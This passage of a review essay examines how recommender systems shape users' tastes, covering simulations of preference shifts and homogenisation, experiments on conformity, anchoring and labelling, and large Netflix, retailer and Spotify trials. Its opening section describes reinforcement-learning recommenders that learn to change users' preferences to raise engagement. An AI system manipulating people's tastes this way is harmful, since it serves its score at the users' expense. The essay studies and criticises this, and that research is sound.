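A recommender can sometimes get more clicks by changing a user's tastes than by serving them. Suppose Ana clicks on half of the videos her feed shows her now, but would click on 80% if she were keen on gossip videos. Making her keen takes ten visits of gossip videos, during which she clicks on only 30%. Over 100 visits with one video each, serving her present tastes gets 50 clicks, while changing them first gets 3 + 72 = 75. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for its total score over a long series of actions, can find the second plan by trial and error, without anyone at the company intending it.

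A short-sighted system, which looks only at the next click, would compare 50% with 30% and never start showing her gossip. But if gossip got 51% today, the same system would show it to her at every visit, and her tastes would shift just as they did under the deliberate plan. Shortening a system's horizon removes its incentive to change people, but the system can still change them.

Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate such shifts before they launch a system. Their method starts from logs of what earlier systems showed people and what those people picked. The researchers train a neural network to estimate each person's tastes at the next step, so that the estimates predict the actual pick under an assumed rule for how tastes turn into choices. They then use the network to simulate the new recommender. In each round, the network estimates Ana's tastes, the recommender chooses what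 to show her, the choice rule generates her pick, and the pick is added to her history.

They tested this on simulated people because they could check the guesses against true preferences only in a simulation. Each person's tastes were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. People chose more predictably when their tastes were near two other points on the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. People also shifted their own tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer. The network trained on 7,500 sequences of ten choices and estimated tastes almost as well as a method given the exact rules for how tastes changed.

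The system trained for long-run engagement moved people's tastes far from where they started and into one small region. The short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues then trained versions that were also rewarded for choices people would have valued with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. The table gives the total value of what people chose, judged by each set of tastes.

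| System in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run system scores best on the standard measure, but what people ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. With the penalty, the two right-hand scores rise sharply. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%. Few companies would voluntarily accept a loss that large, which leaves the penalised long-run system below the ordinary short-sighted one.

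The penalty worked almost as well when the system trained on the network's imitation of the users. The network's estimates of the scores were sometimes far off, but they still ranked the systems correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-run system would benefit from manipulation. The results therefore don't show how often real platforms offer the same opportunity.

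The penalty also needs a baseline, and choosing one is a value judgement. If the baseline is Ana's original tastes, the system is penalised for every change, even if Ana slowly discovers opera. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. Their other baseline, the random feed, stands in for an ideal in which Ana could see everything available and had full control over how her tastes developed. They call the resulting changes "natural", but in the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, a system that picks at random pulls everyone's tastes to the average of the catalogue. If 60% of the videos are gossip, Ana's "natural" tastes end up being mostly for gossip because of choices made by whoever stocked the catalogue. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and Ana's own view of how her tastes should form is an obvious basis for that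 decision, but neither baseline includes it.

### People becoming more alike

Other simulations keep everyone's tastes fixed and look for homogenisation, in which different users' choices become more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated communities of 100 people. Ten new items arrived each round, and each person chose one item they had not chosen before. On average, people could foresee 98% of an item's value to them, so they hardly needed advice. But they favoured items near the top of the list so strongly that the tenth item had to be more than six times as good as the first to be chosen over it.

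Chaney and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with content-based, popularity-based and social-network systems, with a random order, and with an ideal system that ranked items by their true value to each person. They paired each person with whoever the recommender treated as most similar, then measured the overlap in what the two had consumed. Their measure was the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If Ana and Ben have each watched ten films and five are the same, the index is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. People with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same two people would have had under the ideal system.

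When the systems trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained every round, every system except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without making people better off. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates how this can happen with two people, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It then keeps showing them dramas, so it never gets the ratings that would reveal how their tastes differ.

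Losses were uneven in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, and people who got less value than the ideal system would have given them generally also overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier mathematical results, because the model is most likely to treat people as copies of somebody else when its short vectors describe their tastes badly.

The main result depends heavily on how the researchers paired people. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months rebuilding the simulation. They misread the original definition and at first paired people by their true tastes. The mistake affected one line of code among hundreds, but it reversed the conclusion, so that matrix factorisation and content-based filtering homogenised people less than the ideal system did.

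Both measures are reasonable, but they capture different things. People with similar tastes should end up with many of the same items, so an imperfect system that fails to bring them together appears to preserve variety. If the pairs are instead people whom the system classes as similar, it gives them similar lists by design and appears to homogenise them. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem. Every system except the one that recommended items at random still produced more overlap than the ideal, and the popularity-based system produced the most. These results are better evidence for their claim than the ones they led with.

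A recommender could homogenise people without a feedback loop, so homogenisation alone doesn't show that the loop is responsible. To isolate the loop's effect, Krauth and colleagues compared a matrix factorisation model trained on ratings of its own recommendations with the same model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items, which involves no loop. The loop made people's recommendations more alike in a simulated community based on MovieLens ratings, but less alike in a rebuilt version of the environment that Chaney and colleagues had used. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

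They also tested a correction that gives extra weight to ratings of items the system had been unlikely to recommend. The correction improved accuracy in both environments, but reduced overlap only in the one where feedback had caused the overlap. A platform that wants to keep its users distinct therefore first has to find out what is making them alike.

Part of the disagreement in this literature arises because researchers use one word for several things. Winecoff and colleagues note that Jiang and colleagues measured how one person's interests narrow over time, whereas Chaney and colleagues measured overlap between people. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a 2020 simulation by Aridor and others, recommendations kept individuals from narrowing while making them more like one another.

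### The diversity paradox

In a closely related pattern that researchers call the diversity paradox, recommendations increase individual diversity, the variety in each person's choices, but reduce collective diversity, how evenly all users' choices together are spread over the items. Suppose four listeners each play only one artist, and no two play the same one. A recommender then introduces all four to the same two stars, and each listener now divides their plays equally among three artists. Everyone's listening is more varied, but the two stars have gone from none to two thirds of all plays.

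Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, reported this pattern in simulated shopping based on Amazon purchases. The more people followed recommendations, the more varied their own purchases were, but demand became concentrated on fewer products under most of the systems tested. Four months later, nearly the same team argued in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

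The newer study uses purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. It trains and tests a recommender on the first six months of real data, then simulates two years. Each simulated person buys or plays as many items per day as the real one did. For each item, the person picks from the recommender's list of 20 with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains every month on the choices made so far, and after the first year it drops the older simulated choices. The study runs eight recommenders, including matrix factorisation and a model based on neighbouring items, at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

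They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes all of her items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items make up nearly all of her consumption. After two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had lower coefficients, meaning more varied listening, under all eight systems. On Amazon the differences were small, and under some systems moderate reliance made purchases slightly less varied.

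Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as reliance rose. Under one system, SpectralCF, the coefficient for all purchases together rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with complete reliance. Raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 under the same system increased purchases of coffee by 36% and reduced those of other products in the illustration by up to 86%. Three of the systems more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers. With the same set of systems on Last.fm, the overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most, and the model based on neighbouring items slightly reduced it.

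When Barlacchi and colleagues followed people month by month at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell throughout, on both platforms and under every system. People who relied heavily on recommendations began with more varied choices but lost variety in much the same way as everyone else, which is the basis for calling the earlier gain illusory.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused all of the decline over time. Measuring its effect on Ana requires comparing her with an Ana who lived through the same two years without it. The end-of-simulation snapshot makes that comparison, and in the Last.fm data it favours the recommender. The monthly figures do show that a recommender can narrow people's choices even when their own habits play no part, because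 diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 1, when every choice came from the recommender's list.

Some of the decline may also come from the way it is measured. Suppose half of a customer's purchases are coffee and the rest are divided equally among ten other products. If her first three purchases are all different, her coefficient at that point is 0. After a hundred purchases it is about 0.41, though her habits haven't changed. If the monthly figures cover each person's whole history, as the definition implies, we would expect part of the rise in the coefficient to come from longer records.

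The coefficient also leaves out everything a person has never tried, so someone who alternates between two artists counts as perfectly varied. Barlacchi and colleagues recognise this problem in one case, where they attribute the apparent diversification under SpectralCF on Last.fm to people spreading their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

The comparison with an Ana who has no recommender is only as reliable as the rules for her independent choices, which the researchers had to invent. She chooses from a set made up of 40% bestsellers, 40% items she has often consumed before and 20% random items she has never tried. The items change every month but the proportions stay fixed, so even someone who ignores every recommendation keeps encountering bestsellers. Within the set, an item's appeal depends on its overall popularity, chance and a small bonus for rarity, but not on whether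 Ana likes it. Popularity also counts for more as her own choices become less evenly spread across items, which may narrow the choices of simulated people even when they use no recommender.

The samples are also small and unusual. The researchers kept only people active in at least three months of each year, which left about a fifth of the Amazon customers and just over a third of the Last.fm users. In their earlier study, Barlacchi and colleagues found that recommendations made heavy and medium buyers' purchases more varied but hardly affected the lightest tenth of buyers, so the average result depends on who is in the sample. The Amazon customers' starting habits also already reflect the many recommendations they saw on the site before the simulation began.

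The earlier study acknowledges that its choice rule, which the newer one also uses, leaves out price, brand loyalty and the wish for something new. The last omission matters most for a claim about narrowing, because real customers get tired of things, and in the simple rule that Jiang and colleagues analysed, a pull back towards the middle stopped interests from becoming ever more extreme.

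## Controlled experiments on conformity and on being labelled

The simulations of feedback loops had to assume how people respond to recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues, for example, assumed that each person's tastes move a little towards whatever the system shows them. Experiments can test whether real people respond like this, and why.

A recommendation based on Ben's choices could influence Ana in at least three ways. She might try a film because she sees that other people chose it. She might give it a higher rating because the site predicted she would love it. Or she might take the recommendation as a sign of what kind of person she is, and start behaving like that person. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, often in a single short session and without a personalised recommender.

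### Seeing what other people chose

Conformity means following others because one sees what they chose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured its effect on which songs become hits by running the same small market several times at once. On the Music Lab website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the differences between worlds came from chance and from people's reactions to one another.

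*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes two experiments in which some people could see how often each song had been downloaded. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, and people who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second, they saw the songs sorted by downloads, and the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Downloads were also more concentrated in the second experiment, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 to 0.56 across its worlds, compared with 0.28 to 0.42 in the first. Among people in the second experiment who saw no counts, the coefficient was 0.19.

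Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Songs that did best among people who saw no counts rarely failed in any world, and those that did worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other outcome was possible. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international, and downloads were about as concentrated as before. The hits differed less between the two worlds this time, perhaps because these visitors played twice as many songs and so missed fewer good ones.

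None of this shows that the counts changed anyone's taste. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) argue that the counts changed only what people tried. They split each choice into two steps, playing a song and then downloading it, and built a simulation in which counts and screen position affected only the first step. The simulation gave an average Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the second experiment, and the real figure was 0.51. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had set the strength of social influence to fit the results.

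In the older group, people who saw counts downloaded 19.3% of the songs they played, compared with 14.3% for people who didn't. Seeing that a song was popular may have made people like it more, or the counts may have led them to better songs.

People benefited from conforming if the counts led them to better songs. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses the same two-step model to prove that social influence always increases expected downloads when the site ranks songs by how well it expects them to perform, taking quality into account. But popularity can also mislead. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a market with 12,207 participants in which researchers reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Whether Ana gains from following the crowd therefore depends a good deal on how its favourites became popular.

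Music Lab did not personalise anything, since everyone in a world saw the same counts, but it still suggests a risk for systems that do. Deezer recommended to newcomers whatever was popular in the segment of users nearest to them. If two segments started with the same tastes, early chance could give them different hits, which the company might then mistake for a difference in taste. Music Lab didn't test this, and it could hardly have detected a lasting change in a person, since the median visitor played one song and downloaded none, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues.

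A single early opinion can influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site resembling Reddit. They randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. The up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. The down-vote attracted more down-votes, but users also corrected it with more up-votes, so it had no significant effect overall.

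Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, concludes that seeing earlier ratings affects how people rate. But the experiment's artificial votes also led more people to vote, which can raise a score without changing anyone's mind. For example, a comment with 16 up-votes and 4 down-votes has a score of 12. If 25% more people voted and split the same way, it would have 20 up-votes and 5 down-votes, and its score would also be 25% higher, at 15.

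Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, in which a program randomly upvoted, downvoted or ignored 93,019 posts. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that a single vote had a large effect on a post's score four days later. But Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people, so some of this effect probably came from exposure rather than persuasion.

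Popularity doesn't always attract followers. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) added stars, GitHub's version of likes, to 100 software packages chosen at random from 622 new ones. They got some of the stars from acquaintances and bought the rest. One group of packages gained a median of 19 more stars than untreated packages, and a smaller group gained 69 more. Three months later, Shen and Sood detected no effect on downloads. They also used a script to raise the median download count of other packages from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

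The boosts were modest, and the experiments could have missed small effects. Programmers also have good reasons to be sceptical, since bad software can break their own work and many know that stars can be bought. Someone choosing a three-minute video loses little by choosing badly, so Ana may be easier to influence than the programmers were.

Visible popularity can also affect what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,008 participants took turns editing small black-and-white images. Each person saw up to 12 recent images from a collection, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels and added the result. In half of the 128 collections, participants also saw how often others had chosen each image. Those collections became less varied, and success was more concentrated, with a Gini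 coefficient of 0.69 instead of 0.61. Participants who saw popularity also made smaller changes and were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. Separate raters found the images from these collections less attractive and less creative for most of the experiment, although the gap shrank or reversed towards the end.

Gautheron and colleagues asked participants to make images that others would choose, which gave participants a reason to copy successful ones. In this respect, the participants were more like people who make videos for a feed than people who watch them. If video makers respond the same way, feeds could become more alike even if viewers' tastes never change.

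People may follow a majority even when doing so earns them less. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people play a game against 20 bots in which the less popular of two options paid more. They classified 30% as following the majority. That figure is weak evidence of conformity, because someone who tossed a coin in every round would have landed in this group well over a third of the time. The more informative result is that participants who knew the other players were bots made nearly the same choices as those who didn't, although the two groups held different beliefs about how the other players behaved. Knowing that an algorithm is behind a signal may therefore do little to weaken the signal's influence.

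### Seeing a prediction about oneself

Some recommenders show users a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars. A rating predicted for Ana can influence her even if she knows nothing about Ben or Cem. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues altered the predictions that MovieLens users saw while rating films. The users' ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, whether or not these were accurate. Users could also tell when predictions had been manipulated, so noticing a distortion doesn't necessarily protect people from it.

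Anchoring is an effect in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this effect. In two of them, people saw a recommendation, watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards, and the recommendation still influenced their ratings. The third varied how much the recommendation was distorted for each participant, and ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the distortion. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were apparently treating the prediction as evidence rather than reacting to any number they saw.

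Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ana would have given a film 3 stars, but the site predicts 4.5 and she gives it 3.5. The measured error falls from 1.5 stars to 1 because the prediction changed her rating. If her usual rating is 3, the extra half star also counts in the neighbour formula as evidence that the film is better than average, which raises the prediction for Ben. Cosley and colleagues worried that ratings influenced by a recommender would be less useful for making recommendations to other people.

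In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) later looked for ways to display ratings that would reduce the distortion. A simpler option would be to hide the prediction until the user has rated the item. But Ana would still have seen it if she used it to choose the film, and recommender systems show predictions to help people choose.

A higher rating could mean that Ana enjoyed the film more, or that she enjoyed it no more than she would have anyway but the 4.5 changed her idea of what deserves four stars. Researchers can't tell which from a rating taken straight after viewing. To find a preference shift, they would need to see whether Ana later chose more films of the same kind when no predictions were shown.

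Anchoring on a number is also less relevant to social media. The feed on X calculates the chance that Ana will like or share a post but never shows her that number, so if the feed changes her tastes, it must do so in some other way.

### Being told what one is like

A recommendation can imply something about a person even when it shows no popularity count or score. Social psychologists have long known that labels can affect behaviour. In a classic study described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, people who had donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone called them "charitable". Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, tested whether an advert could work the same way if people believed a company had chosen it because of their online behaviour.

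Researchers ran four studies on targeted online adverts. In one, 188 college students began by spending ten minutes online, according to Ohio State News' *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*. In another, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an advert for a "green" product that they believed matched their browsing history. PsyPost reports that they were also more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause later.

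The donation helps to separate this effect from conformity and anchoring. Conformity could explain why someone buys a product that others bought, and anchoring why they rate it highly, but neither explains well why an advert for one product would lead someone to give money to a cause. Summers and colleagues argue that the advert first changed how people saw themselves, and that they then acted in line with the new self-image.

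People accepted the label only if they knew that the advertiser had inferred it from their behaviour. Adverts that targeted their age or gender did not have this effect. The inference also had to be at least moderately accurate, so that people could connect it with things they had done. Someone who has never shown any interest in the environment will probably think the company has made a mistake if an advert implies that they care about it.

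Better predictions from a recommender are usually in users' interests, but they are also more believable as descriptions of those users. A newcomer whose recommendations come from her age and country can easily dismiss them, whereas Ana may take a suggestion more seriously if she knows it comes from years of her own viewing. If the system detects a mild interest in gossip videos and shows her that inference, she might come to think of herself as someone who loves gossip.

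Explanations could therefore have a drawback. Most posts in a feed come without a stated reason, so Ana may never see them as comments on her character. A note such as "because you often watch gossip videos" would help her spot a bad inference, but it would also show her how the system has labelled her.

It is uncertain how far this applies to peer-based recommendation, because Summers and colleagues studied adverts and told people about inferences from their own behaviour, not from that of similar users. A donation after one advert also doesn't show that someone's self-image has changed permanently. A feed might repeat a label thousands of times, which could strengthen the effect or lead people to ignore the label.

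People can also resent labels based on a group they belong to. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of adverts for Band-Aids from 1 to 9. The average was 6.99 when the researchers said the adverts were for a general audience, but 6.24 when they said the company was targeting only Black customers with designs it thought they would prefer. Group targeting made the adverts seem moderately less fair, but both averages were on the fair side of the scale, so the experiment does not show that most participants rejected the adverts. People were more receptive when an advert gave a reason for the targeting.

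### "People who like this also like"

Companies can often describe the same recommendation by referring to other customers or to the product. In *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings* (2019), Gai and Klesse compared phrases such as "People who like this also like" and "Similar to this item" in six experiments. Neither phrase describes what kind of person the user is, but the first shows that the recommendation depends on people who share one of the user's tastes. This makes the experiments a more direct test of how users react to peer-based guesses.

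Two of the experiments ran in the Chinese app WeChat, where a publisher placed recommendations below its daily headline article. In the first, which used 62 recommended articles over 31 days, 0.72% of the headline article's readers clicked when the label mentioned other people, compared with 0.51% when it mentioned the topic. That is about two extra clicks per thousand readers. In the second, which used 66 new articles, the rates were 1.25% and 1.06% after Gai and Klesse adjusted for when the articles had first appeared. The second result is fragile because chance could explain the difference without that adjustment. They also left out one article with an unusually high number of clicks, and including it would have made the effect statistically insignificant.

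The later experiments better show when people accept the guess. In one, 403 Americans looked at 50 paintings and could ask to see another painting whenever they liked one. Mentioning other people raised the share who asked to see another by about 8 percentage points among people who never visited art museums, but made no significant difference among those who visited often. Gai and Klesse suggest that experienced people regard their tastes as more individual, so they don't expect a stranger who shares one preference to share the next. This reaction is sensible, since collaborative filtering works worst for people with unusual combinations of tastes.

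In two experiments with books, mentioning other customers also worked better when participants found the first book attractive. In the larger experiment, the pattern was no longer statistically significant when Gai and Klesse included people who couldn't remember which phrase they had seen. The idea is still plausible, because if Ana disliked a book, she has little reason to read what its fans enjoy.

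The phrase made people less inclined to click when the other people seemed different from them. In an experiment with 316 participants, some saw that at least 95% of a book's fans were of the other gender. Their click rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower than that of people who saw only "Similar book to this". In another experiment, participants aged 25 or over were 0.89 points less willing to click, on a ten-point scale, when the site said that interested customers were 18 to 24 than when the label mentioned only the product.

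Zhang, Balaji and colleagues (2022) provide a partial replication. In four studies, labels such as "customers who viewed this also viewed" made people more willing to click than labels that invited them to compare similar items. This supports the general advantage of mentioning other customers, but stated willingness to click is weaker evidence than actual clicks.

People in these experiments gave more weight to strangers' preferences when they had little experience of their own and less when the strangers seemed unlike them. But to judge whether a peer group is relevant, people need to know something about who is in it. Gai and Klesse advise companies either to hide details that make other customers look different or to emphasise customers who resemble the user. This might well increase clicks, but it would also deprive Ana of the information she needs to decide that Ben's choices are a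 poor guide to hers.

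## Large trials on working platforms

Companies can run more realistic tests than the short experiments on conformity and labels by giving randomly chosen users a different version of the real system and comparing what the groups then watch or buy.

### Netflix's frozen recommender

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days between February and April 2025, one group kept the recommender in use at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released, a design engineers call a holdback. The updates were routine changes, such as redesigned ranking models and different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. None was meant to promote titles based on their popularity.

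To measure concentration, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the titles' shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>N</sub>²

Suppose four titles have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all plays. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which is also the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. If 5 percentage points of plays move from the most popular title to the third, the index falls by 5%, to 0.285.

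Under the updated system, the index was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. Viewing changed much less than Netflix's recommendations, probably because people also search for titles and continue series they have started. Still, two plays picked at random were slightly less likely to match, so the updates did not homogenise viewing. Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the trial shows the effect of improving a personalised system, not of having one.

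A low index also doesn't show that anyone has varied or freely formed tastes. If Netflix assigned each subscriber a different genre and showed them nothing else, plays would be spread widely across the catalogue, but each subscriber would be limited to one genre they hadn't chosen.

The number of distinct titles watched per person did rise, by 1.2%. Total plays rose by 0.62% and viewing hours by 0.37%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.37% is about 13 extra minutes over the 60 days.

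Aridor and colleagues also ranked titles by how often people played them, calling the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. The updates moved recommendations and plays from superstars to the middle tail and hardly affected the long tail. Some economists, by contrast, had predicted that the middle would lose out to hits and niche products.

The researchers start their explanation with popularity bias. A recommender has far more data about hits than about other titles, so it recommends a hit when it can't predict what someone would like best. A better system needs less data to identify the people who would prefer something else. Suppose that, out of 1,000 viewers, 200 would most enjoy a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure documentary. If an update identifies another 5% of the drama's audience and another 20% of the documentary's, ten people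 get the drama instead of a hit, but only two get the documentary.

The trial doesn't test this explanation, because the model behind it assumes that the middle tail gains most. Aridor and colleagues argue that the assumption suits a mature system, which already matches hits to the people who like them, but they don't expect it to hold for every recommender. The result is good news for people whose favourites are moderately popular but offers little to fans of obscure titles. Averages across millions of subscribers also can't show whether someone with a rare combination of tastes, such as Ana's slasher films and musicals, got better recommendations.

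The number of titles people watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter, rose by 1.3%, and positive thumbs ratings rose by 0.57%. But of the titles people started, they watched a slightly smaller share for that long and rated a slightly smaller share positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the updates led people to start extra titles they would otherwise have skipped. When they tried to allow for this, they couldn't tell whether the remaining choices were better or worse matches.

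The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title also rose, by 0.5%. This could mean that the suggestions had become more useful, or that people were getting out of the habit of looking for titles themselves.

All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the findings suit the company. This doesn't justify dismissing a randomised trial of this size, but Netflix controls the data, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment or easily examine outcomes the company chose not to report.

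### What personalisation adds

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler methods. They use a choice model, which learns from people's past choices and then predicts what they would do under conditions that nobody has tried. Theirs covers about two million US subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. Each day, each person in the model watches one title or nothing, depending on how appealing the titles are:

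appeal = match between the person's tastes and the title + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

The system represents the person's tastes as a vector calculated from the ordered list of what they have watched. The size of the bonus depends on the title and its position on the home page.

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of taste. Netflix adds random variation to its recommendations to learn about users, and the researchers used this variation. They then checked the model against a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed one kind of title more often and others less often, and the researchers measured which titles gained the lost viewing. For example, if the titles shown less often lost 100 plays and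 one series gained 20, the diversion to that series was 20%. The diversion figures predicted by the model had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones.

This strongly supports the model's predictions about modest changes to the home page. The experiment did not test replacing the whole recommender, which would be a much larger change. The table shows the model's predictions for three replacements, compared with the current system. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day.

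| Replacement in the model by Zielnicki and colleagues | Engagement | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl–Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Netflix used matrix factorisation about ten years earlier. Going back to it would reduce engagement by 4%, while the two months of updates in the holdback trial raised engagement by about a twentieth of that. This comparison may overstate the current system's advantage, because the researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation. But people might come to trust worse recommendations less, which would make the losses larger than the model predicts.

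The two measures of concentration change by very different amounts when a popularity chart replaces Netflix's recommender. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, probably because most titles in a big catalogue get few plays under any system. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index rises much more, because it depends mainly on the biggest titles and a popularity chart sends everyone to those. Readers of a study that reported only the Gini coefficient would conclude that the replacement makes almost no difference to diversity.

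According to Aridor and colleagues, about 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations. That figure describes where people found what they watched, and it greatly overstates how much viewing depends on good recommendations. The model predicts that if every recommendation were random, people would still watch something on 84% as many days, because they could search, continue a series or settle for something else.

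Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who get a recommendation are more likely to watch the title than an average person without one. To illustrate with invented numbers in roughly the proportions they found, suppose that 1 in 1,000 average viewers would watch a certain thriller on a given day without a recommendation, and 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. Among the people to whom Netflix actually recommends it, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 watch it with the recommendation. The difference to explain, between average viewers without a recommendation and the people who actually get one, is 29 in 1,000.

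Selection accounts for 15 of the 29 (16 − 1), because Netflix chose people who were already more likely to watch the thriller. Exposure, the effect of recommending the thriller to an average viewer, accounts for 2 (3 − 1). Targeting accounts for the other 12 (14 − 2), because the recommendation adds 14 viewers per 1,000 among the chosen people and only 2 among average viewers. In the study itself, selection explained 51.3% of the difference, targeting 41.9% and exposure 6.8%. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, which fits the result of the holdback trial.

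On these estimates, Netflix's recommender works mostly by finding people already inclined to watch a title. That supports the defence that recommenders serve existing tastes, but the model can't be used to tell where those tastes came from. The model revises a person's tastes after everything they watch, and the researchers did not try to separate viewing that changes tastes from viewing that reveals them. They also decline to say how much users benefit, since people could be watching more for reasons that are better or worse for them.

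### Why earlier trials disagreed

An older trial found that collaborative filtering concentrated sales. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer over two weeks in August 2013. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw a panel of products under the heading "People who viewed this item also viewed", and another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases.

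Both panels concentrated purchases on fewer kinds of product, and the purchase-based one had the stronger effect. It raised the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share from 10.0% to 14.5%. But individual customers didn't clearly buy a narrower range. More of them bought from several subcategories, and they tended to branch out into the same ones. This resembles the diversity paradox in the simulations, although the evidence about individuals is weak because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks.

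Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but they increased sales of popular products more, so niche products lost market share. The maker of an obscure board game could therefore be better off with recommendations, even though they make sales more concentrated among popular products.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found nearly the opposite pattern on Spotify. Their trial included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, these users saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts on the home screen. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the other group, a neural network chose podcasts using each person's music history as well as demographic data. The trial therefore tested how much individual behaviour adds to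 demographic filtering.

It added a lot, since the personalised shelf led to 28.90% more podcast streams. But individual diversity was lower. The researchers sorted podcasts into 13 categories and calculated each listener's Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ [share of a category × ln(share of that category)]

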